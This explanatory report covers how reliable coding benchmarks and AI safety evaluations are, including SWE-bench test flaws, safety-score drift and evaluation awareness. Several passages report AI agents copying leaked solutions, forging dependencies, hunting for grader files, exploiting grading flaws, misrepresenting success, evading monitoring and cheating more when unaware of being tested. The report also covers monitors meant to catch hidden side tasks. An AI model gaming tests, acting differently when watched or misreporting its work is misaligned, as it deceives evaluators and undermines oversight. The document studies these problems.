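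| Compare public tasks with private or new ones | Memorization, tuning to the public tasks | The private tasks are harder |
| Compare scores with judgments of useful work | Any gap between passing and being useful | The judgment applies a standard that the task never set |

#### Persistent failures

Most audits of failures give no false alarm rate, because nobody knows which tasks are sound. Aggarwal and Hu measured this rate for a pair of judges, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol. They gave both judges each task's description and tests, and asked whether the tests would reject some reasonable, correct fix. A task counted as overly strict only if both judges flagged it. On 206 tasks already labeled as strict or sound, the pair caught 89% of the strict ones and wrongly flagged 4% of the sound ones, compared with 18% for GPT-6.1 Sol alone.

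The pair then flagged 23% of the tasks in Verified and 35% of those in Pro. The known sound tasks were easy ones that at least 90% of leading submissions solve, so the error rate could be higher on borderline tasks. Aggarwal and Hu had no known sound tasks from Pro.

They checked the Verified flags by running code. They collected 2,186 patches that had failed only the tests specific to the issue, and had Claude loosen those tests wherever they required something the issue didn't specify. In one Django task, a date widget crashes when someone enters an enormous year, and the test requires the fixed widget to return "0-0-0", which the issue doesn't specify. The loosened tests still had to reject the unfixed code and accept the developers' fix. 61% of the failed patches passed the loosened tests.

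Loosening any test lets more patches pass, so Aggarwal and Hu also made Claude loosen tests on 79 tasks that neither judge had flagged. On those tasks, 29% of the patches that had failed then passed. In four of the five tasks that produced most of these passes, the patches they inspected fixed the reported case but missed a related one. Some of the 61% are probably wrong in the same way.

METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) suggests the problem is much smaller. Project maintainers reviewed 31 patches that had failed Verified's tests, covering 27 issues, and found valid patches for only one issue. With so few issues, the true rate could be as high as 19%. The patches also came from older agents, whose failures were more often real, and maintainers consider more than whether the code works. Still, the result is a reason not to treat all of Aggarwal and Hu's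 rescued patches as correct.

#### Copied answers

An agent with internet access may be able to look up a fix instead of remembering it. In June 2026, before OpenAI's retraction, the analytics firm Artificial Analysis dropped Pro from its coding index because some models had copied solutions from a project's commit history, which records its past and later changes.

A direct test is to cut off access to the leaked solutions and run the agent again. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) reports that one frontier model had copied reference solutions verbatim from GitHub on 351 tasks that it solved. With GitHub blocked, it solved only 237 of them, and the loss of 114 tasks lowered its score on the public suite by almost 16 points. The paper also cites a separate repair of Pro in which blocking leaks turned 186 of one model's passes into failures and only 15 of its failures into passes,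 a split far too uneven to be chance. Some of the new failures may be false alarms, in which the agent could no longer download a software package it needed.

#### Private and newly written tasks

GPT-5 scored 41.8% on Pro's public tasks and 15.7% on the 276 private tasks from startups. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 42.7% and 9.1%. Memorization could contribute to these gaps, but the startups' code is also different and may be harder to work with. Deng and colleagues kept secret another 858 tasks that resemble the public ones, which would make a fairer comparison. If public scores rose much faster than scores on the secret tasks, memorization or tuning to the public tasks would be the likely cause.

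New tasks avoid the problem of published solutions, at least at first. Artificial Analysis replaced Pro in its index with Datacurve's DeepSWE. According to *Epoch AI*, DeepSWE's 113 tasks are original and their solutions were never added to the public projects. Its handwritten graders check behavior rather than a particular implementation. The Decoder reports that the switch raised Codex with GPT-5.5 from 65 to 76 on the index, moving it past Claude Code with Opus 4.8, which had 73. Anyone tracking the index over time would have seen an 11-point gain that came from the change of benchmark.

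DeepSWE also spreads models' scores further apart than Pro does. VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard* put GPT-5.5 at 70%, sixteen points ahead of the next model, and reported that Datacurve had found wrong verdicts in about a third of the Pro trials it reviewed. But Datacurve was promoting a rival benchmark, and a wider spread doesn't by itself make a ranking more accurate.

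Writing tasks from scratch doesn't guarantee clear instructions either. *TestJack* (2026) classed 29 of DeepSWE's 113 prompts as underspecified, meaning that the prompt left out a requirement that the reference solution meets but most successful models don't. This is milder than Pro's problem. Those models passed without meeting the requirement, so DeepSWE's tests generally don't enforce it, and the ambiguous prompt doesn't necessarily lead to a wrong verdict.

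### The benchmark authors' repair

Pro's developers responded in October 2026 with a new version, V2. Jeff Da co-led both versions. V2 cites OpenAI's 30% estimate without disputing it. Dan and colleagues repaired 391 of the 731 public tasks and discarded 89, leaving 642. The 480 affected tasks are 66% of the suite, but this doesn't mean two thirds of the old verdicts were wrong. For 223 of the repaired tasks, the only specific change was to grading files, for example to run the relevant tests instead of the whole project's.

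Their last round of audits flagged 200 tasks, coincidentally the same number that OpenAI's agents flagged. Twenty-three engineers spent 404 hours checking the flags and rejected those on 45 tasks. The most common rejected claim was that the instructions gave away the solution. Some flaws were found only because strong agents had tried the tasks. An audit of failed runs found 39 tasks that looked faulty but had been missed by a comparison of the instructions, tests and reference fix. This may be why Verified's reviewers missed so many flaws in 2024, when few agents could write a good alternative solution that a faulty test would reject.

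When an instruction and its tests disagreed, Dan and colleagues changed the instruction or dropped the task, whereas Terminal-Bench's maintainers had more often changed the tests. A second engineer, who had seen neither the original task nor the reference fix, then had to solve the task from the new instruction alone. This check is strong evidence that the new instructions are sufficient, but they also give agents more information than the old ones did. In one task, the hidden test checks that the program drops ".app" from an application's name. No system tested on the old version had solved the task, but all five systems solved it once the instruction mentioned the suffix.

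V2 also blocks network access during a run and grades each patch in a fresh container. This caught agents that had forged a missing software dependency outside their patch and whose solutions would have passed under the old procedure.

Claude Opus 5 solves 99.4% of V2, all but four tasks, and the weakest system listed solves 87.2%. On a subset of 51 hard tasks, the same systems score between 52.9% and 98.0%, though the subset can't separate the top four. V2 could still serve as a regression suite. But the fixes are publicly available and older than the models, and Dan and colleagues acknowledge that blocking the network doesn't address memorization during training, so the near-perfect scores could come from either skill or memorization.

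### Whether a maintainer would accept the code

METR tested how well passing Verified's tests reflects real work by asking four maintainers from three of the benchmark's projects to review patches as they normally would, without knowing who wrote them. The AI patches came from agents using five models, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Sonnet 4.5. METR's figures imply that the maintainers would have merged a little over a third of the AI patches that passed the tests.

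The maintainers also accepted only 68% of 47 human patches that the projects had merged years earlier. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, so that 34% would become 50%. Even after this adjustment, the maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the passing AI patches, and the models' scores fell by an average of 24 points. Some of the rejected patches were badly styled, and others broke other code or didn't fix the problem.

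The gap may also have been growing, because acceptance rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than the test score. This is weak evidence, because the standard error was 5.5 points and the difference shrank when METR kept only the models that had been the best at their release. The agents had one attempt and no feedback, while human developers usually revise their code after a review. METR doesn't conclude that the models couldn't write acceptable patches.

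This review covered Verified and models up to September 2025. V2's checks show that its tasks are solvable and its grading is more accurate, but they don't test whether anyone would want the code. A blind review of passing V2 patches, mixed with the original human patches, would test that directly.

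## Safety scores across model generations and models that recognise a test

Companies that use a chat model often keep quoting its safety scores after they move to the next version. *The Moving Target* (Fan, Li and colleagues, July 2026) tested whether those scores carry over to the new version. The audit covers three successive generations in each of four open chat model families (Yi, Qwen, Mistral and Gemma), with no model larger than 12 billion parameters.

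Each of the 12 models answered the same 200 questions from each of five benchmarks, which cover common falsehoods (TruthfulQA), social bias (BBQ and CrowS-Pairs), toxic language (ToxiGen) and needless refusals (XSTest). Every question came in three prompt wordings, for about 36,000 answers. Four model lines, five benchmarks and two steps between generations give 40 changes in score. The average absolute change was 8.00 points, and scores fell in 19 of the 40 cases (47.5%). The table gives some of the scores.

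| Line and benchmark | First generation | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, TruthfulQA | 42.5% | 51.3% | 24.7% |
| Qwen, BBQ | 40.7% | 65.0% | 43.0% |
| Gemma, BBQ | 31.7% | 30.3% | 65.0% |
| Mistral, TruthfulQA | 50.8% | 51.2% | 50.0% |

Scores rose by 2.3 points on average when drops were counted as negative, so newer models did slightly better overall. That average is a poor guide to any one upgrade, since Qwen's scores moved by 11.3 points on average and Mistral's by 3.7.

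### A reference for chance

An average of absolute changes is above zero even if no model improves or gets worse, because chance moves every score a little. To find out how much, Fan and colleagues pooled the three generations' answers for each line, benchmark and wording into one success rate. They then drew random scores for each generation from that rate 5,000 times. The average change was 2.22 points across the simulations and below 3.30 in 99.9% of them.

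The 2.22 is close to what a direct calculation gives. A score based on 600 independent answers with a 55% success rate has a standard deviation of 2.0 points, and the difference between two such scores has a standard deviation of 2.9 points. The average absolute difference is about 0.8 times that, or 2.3 points.

But the answers aren't independent. All the models saw the same questions, which makes the real differences between scores less noisy than the simulated ones. The three wordings of a question also tend to succeed or fail together, which makes the real differences noisier. Fan and colleagues stored only totals, so they couldn't compute the exact noise. They therefore describe the observed change as 3.6 times the reference and don't claim statistical significance. At worst, the three wordings would always get the same verdict, and each score would rest on only 200 independent answers.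 Chance would then produce changes of about 4 points, half the observed change.

The scores almost certainly changed by more than chance, but it is less clear that the models' truthfulness or fairness changed too. Four of the five benchmarks were modified versions, and for two of those a simple rule determined the correct answers. The software capped replies at 64 tokens, even when the prompt asked for reasoning first, and then took the first or last option letter as the answer. Qwen's fall to 24.7% on TruthfulQA may partly reflect a new way of phrasing answers, much as formatting marks sharply lowered GPT-4's code score in 2023. Model size doesn't explain the changes, since scores still changed by an average of 7.68 points across the five steps between models of the same size.

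The data support Fan and colleagues' narrow conclusion that a safety score applies to one checkpoint (one saved version of a model) and should be reported with the checkpoint's identifier and the test date. Anyone who adopts a new release should measure it again.

### What changes from one system card to the next

Anthropic tests each new model on a set of evaluations that keeps changing, and publishes the results in a document called a system card. As Anthropic explains in *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026), calling a model "safer than its predecessor" means that it scored better on a set of evaluations someone built.

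The broadest of these tests is the automated behavioral audit. An investigator model receives a short scenario description, plays the user, supplies tools and tries to draw out bad behavior from the model under study. A judge model then scores the transcript for behaviors such as deceiving the user or bypassing an approval step. The April figures below come from *Automated Behavioral Audit*, a summary of the card for Claude Mythos Preview. The September figures come from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which are two configurations of one model.

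| | April 2026 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Scenarios | about 1,150 | about 2,100 |
| Sessions per model | 2,300 | about 4,100 |
| Qualities scored | about 30 | several dozen |
| Investigator | earlier models | Mythos 5 and a variant without safeguards |
| Judge | an earlier model | Mythos 5 |

Mythos 5 came out in June, so the April audit must have used other models in both roles. By September, Anthropic had also added scenarios and metrics for attempts to escape a sandbox.

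The mix of scenarios affects a model's overall scores because the judge scores nearly every transcript on every quality. A conversation about personal finance, for example, also gets a score for political propaganda. Suppose 100 of 1,000 scenarios invite propaganda, and a model averages 4 out of 10 on those and 1 on the rest, for an overall score of 1.3. If the team adds 1,000 scenarios on other subjects and the model averages 1 on those too, its overall score falls to 1.15 and it looks less inclined to propaganda. Anthropic warns that absolute values are often hard to interpret and that the scores are useful mainly for comparing models.

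A comparison is fair only if the older models were also run through the new audit. The September card says that "each model" gets about 4,100 sessions, and its charts for older models use the same number. This strongly implies that Anthropic reran the older models, but the card never explicitly says so. For two other tests, in which an agent tries to hide a harmful side task from a monitor, the card does say that Anthropic upgraded the monitor, searched for more effective prompts and then ran every model with every prompt.

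Comparisons within a card are therefore probably sound. In September, Mythos 5.1 did slightly worse than Opus 5 on overall misaligned behavior and better than Mythos 5 and Sonnet 5. A chart that joined the April score to the September one would mix two suites and two judges. Shared models might provide a way to link successive cards. In July, Anthropic compared Opus 5 with Sonnet 5, Opus 4.8 and Mythos 5, and three of those four models appear again in September. As with Terminal-Bench, however, a constant correction could be wrong for some models.

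A single model can also get different scores on two sets of tasks in the same card. On a fixed set of training environments that older models had also used, an automated classifier never flagged Mythos 5.1 for misusing credentials. Across all its training environments, including newer ones, the rate was 0.43%. Comparing that figure with an older model's rate on the fixed set would suggest a decline in safety that may not exist.

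Other breaks are harder to repair:

- Published baselines can be wrong. In September 2025, Anthropic corrected results for one coding test in Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4, which had come out in May.
- A series can end. Willison (2025) quotes Anthropic's explanation for withholding Claude Haiku 4.5's full results on scenarios that invite blackmail, murder and framing someone for a crime. The model had often said that it was in a test.
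- The threshold can move. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* criticizes a rewritten standard for chemical and biological risk. Because the new bar is higher, a model that falls short of it might still have reached the old one.

Comparisons between companies are even weaker. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026), a survey of 373 studies, found that developers use different protocols, numbers of attempts and judges. It treats a system card as good evidence of what a company did, but not as independent evidence that one model is safer than another.

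### A higher score from recognition alone

Haiku 4.5's comments are an example of evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) distinguishes between recognising a test, saying so, and acting on that recognition. Recognition distorts a score only if the model acts on it.

Let w be the share of tests that a model recognizes, a the share of recognized tests in which it behaves acceptably, and b the same share for unrecognized ones. Its score is

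S = wa + (1 − w)b

Some invented figures show how recognition can raise the score:

| | w | a | b | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 10% | 99% | 90% | 90.9% |
| New model, same behavior | 60% | 99% | 90% | 95.4% |
| New model, worse when unaware | 60% | 99% | 79% | 91.0% |

In the second row, measured failures fall by about half, from 9.1% to 4.6%. A company could truthfully report this drop, but customers whose requests never look like tests would see both models fail 10% of the time. In the third row, the new model fails twice as often as the old one when it doesn't suspect a test, yet it still gets a slightly higher score.

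No one can read w, a and b directly from transcripts. Comparing runs in which the model voiced suspicion with runs in which it didn't fails to isolate the effect of awareness, because the scenarios can differ too. For example, a scenario that invites murder is both easier to recognize as a test and easier to refuse. *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (2026) found more refusals when models suspected a test, but describes the link as only correlational. It also distinguishes suspicion of a safety test from suspicion of a capability test. If a model starts to suspect more capability tests, its total rate of awareness can rise while its rate of suspecting safety tests stays the same.

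### Stated and unstated suspicion

The easiest way to estimate how often a model recognises a test is to have a judge look for suspicion in the model's visible reasoning. *Value Leakage* (2026), for example, uses a scale from 1 to 7 and counts scores of 4 or more as aware. The cutoff affects the rate, so rates from studies with different cutoffs may not be comparable.

Hobbhahn (2025) reported in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* that evaluation awareness rose from 1–2% for Claude Sonnet 3.7 to 20.6% for experimental models trained with reinforcement learning. Some models searched the test environment for files with names like "grader.py". In June 2026, Anthropic found significantly more stated awareness of being tested in Claude Sonnet 5 than in earlier models.

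A model may recognise a test without mentioning it in its output. In one long audit session, Mythos 5.1 played a companion to a user who had become dependent on it. It behaved well, repeatedly steering the user toward friends and a therapist. Nobody had mentioned a test. Anthropic examined the session with a natural language autoencoder, a tool that translates a model's internal activity into text, and at several points the resulting text described the conversation as a graded exercise. The model's visible reasoning mentioned a possible role-play only briefly, and much later.

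A model that says less often that it suspects a test may therefore be recognising fewer tests or just writing about them less. Mythos 5.1 was also better than all earlier Claude models except Mythos Preview at controlling what its reasoning contains when instructed to, so a lack of stated suspicion is even weaker evidence that it didn't recognise a test.

The newest figures also use internal readouts. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) quotes them from the card for Mythos 5.2, which came out in November. An investigator with interpretability tools reviewed each audit transcript, and a judge scored the evidence of awareness from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means the readouts connected awareness to a specific choice the model made.

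| Model | Transcripts scoring 6 or more |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 32% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 35% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 36% |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | 43% |

The main objection in cheema's post is that the card barely estimates the direction or size of awareness's effect on the model's behavior. A choice shaped by awareness could be better or worse than the one the model would otherwise have made. If the gap between a and b were 9 points, as in the invented example, a rise in recognition from 32% to 43% would add about one point to the score; if the gap were 50 points, it would add more than five. The readouts also come from a model, and may misdescribe what they translate.

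### Realistic tests and real use

Evaluators can try to make tests harder to recognize. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* describes how OpenAI takes recent conversations with real users, removes identifying details and has a new model continue them. OpenAI has extended this method to agents that use tools, and says the results have influenced decisions about deployment.

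Replayed conversations still differ from future ones because an older model wrote the earlier replies, and users might have responded differently to the new model. Anthropic starts only a few of its audits from real sessions, partly because one model's transcripts look unfamiliar to another. Making the scenarios more realistic also creates a new version of the suite, so evaluators need to run older models on it too.

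Data from real use almost entirely avoid the problem of models recognising a test, but they are hard to compare with test scores. Zhang (2026), in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, studied 8,600 sessions with coding agents. About 2% contained a severe case of misrepresenting success, and about 2% contained a severe case of evading monitoring. Anthropic monitored its own staff's use and found that Fable 5.1 circumvented restrictions in less than 0.01% of completions. Anthropic's rate is at least 200 times lower, but it is measured per completion, and a session can contain many completions. At 0.01% per completion, about 1% of sessions with 100 independent completions would include a case. The two studies also used different models, definitions and detectors.

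### Changing what the model believes

A controlled experiment keeps the task fixed and changes only the model's belief that it is being tested. Researchers can do this by altering the model's internal activity. They first train a probe, a simple classifier that takes this activity as input, to distinguish test prompts from ordinary ones. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), probes did this in all six models with an AUC above 0.7, where guessing scores 0.5. Researchers can then strengthen or weaken the corresponding pattern of activity while the model works, which is called steering.

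Hobbhahn reports that models took more covert harmful actions when researchers removed their awareness of being tested, and fewer when researchers added it. This is good evidence that recognising a test can improve a model's behaviour and so inflate its safety score. But a probe may detect the format of typical test questions instead of the idea of a test. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), a study of 37 open models, therefore treats what a probe detects as a separate question. Steering can also disturb other representations in the model, so researchers need to check that an equally strong change in an unrelated direction doesn't have the same effect.

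The simpler method is to tell the model that it is being tested. In a quick experiment, peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, used a programming environment that tempts models to cheat and added one line identifying it as part of a benchmark of agent behavior. Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%.

The 34% probably understates how often the model cheats when it doesn't recognize a test, because it may have recognized some of the unaltered tests. If it recognized a third of them and cheated on 7% of those, it must have cheated on about 48% of the rest to average 34%. This assumes that a blunt announcement has the same effect as the model recognizing a test on its own, which is far from certain. peralice calls the results, which come from a single environment, very tentative. Fable 5.2 did exploit an accidental grading flaw in a Terminal-Bench task.

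### When awareness changes little

The same line barely affected Fable 5.1, whose cheating rate went from 57% to 53%. Other evidence suggests that recognition often has a small effect. Anthropic could largely distinguish tests from real use by Sonnet 5's internal activity, but saw only modest effects on its behavior. Internal readouts of Mythos 5.1 included cases where the model appeared to think an environment was fake and took an unauthorized action anyway. Those cases came from an early version and mostly from transcripts already flagged as concerning, so they can't show how common this is.

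*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026), from OpenAI, is the most direct challenge to the idea that awareness makes a model look safer than it is. It compared six models' decisions in safety tests with comparable decisions in real use. The tests were long tasks in which an agent met a warning, restriction or obstacle and had to decide what to do. All six models did worse in the tests. In the formula, a may be lower than b, in which case more recognition would make a model look less safe than it is.

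Part of the gap could come from the tests containing harder situations than real use, since the two never match perfectly. An experiment on the tests alone avoids this problem. Telling the agents that they were being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling them what the evaluation was meant to measure raised their success rates substantially, and giving them a false objective lowered those rates. The gap was also largest for the models that most often stated a wrong objective. For example, an agent may continue despite a warning if it mistakes the warning for a test of its persistence.

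This doesn't refute the steering experiments, which used other models and other tasks. OpenAI says awareness has already influenced the results of some alignment evaluations. The effect seems to depend on the model and on the purpose it infers for the test, so evaluators have to estimate it again for each release. An estimate from Fable 5.1 in September would have missed most of the effect in Fable 5.2 two months later.
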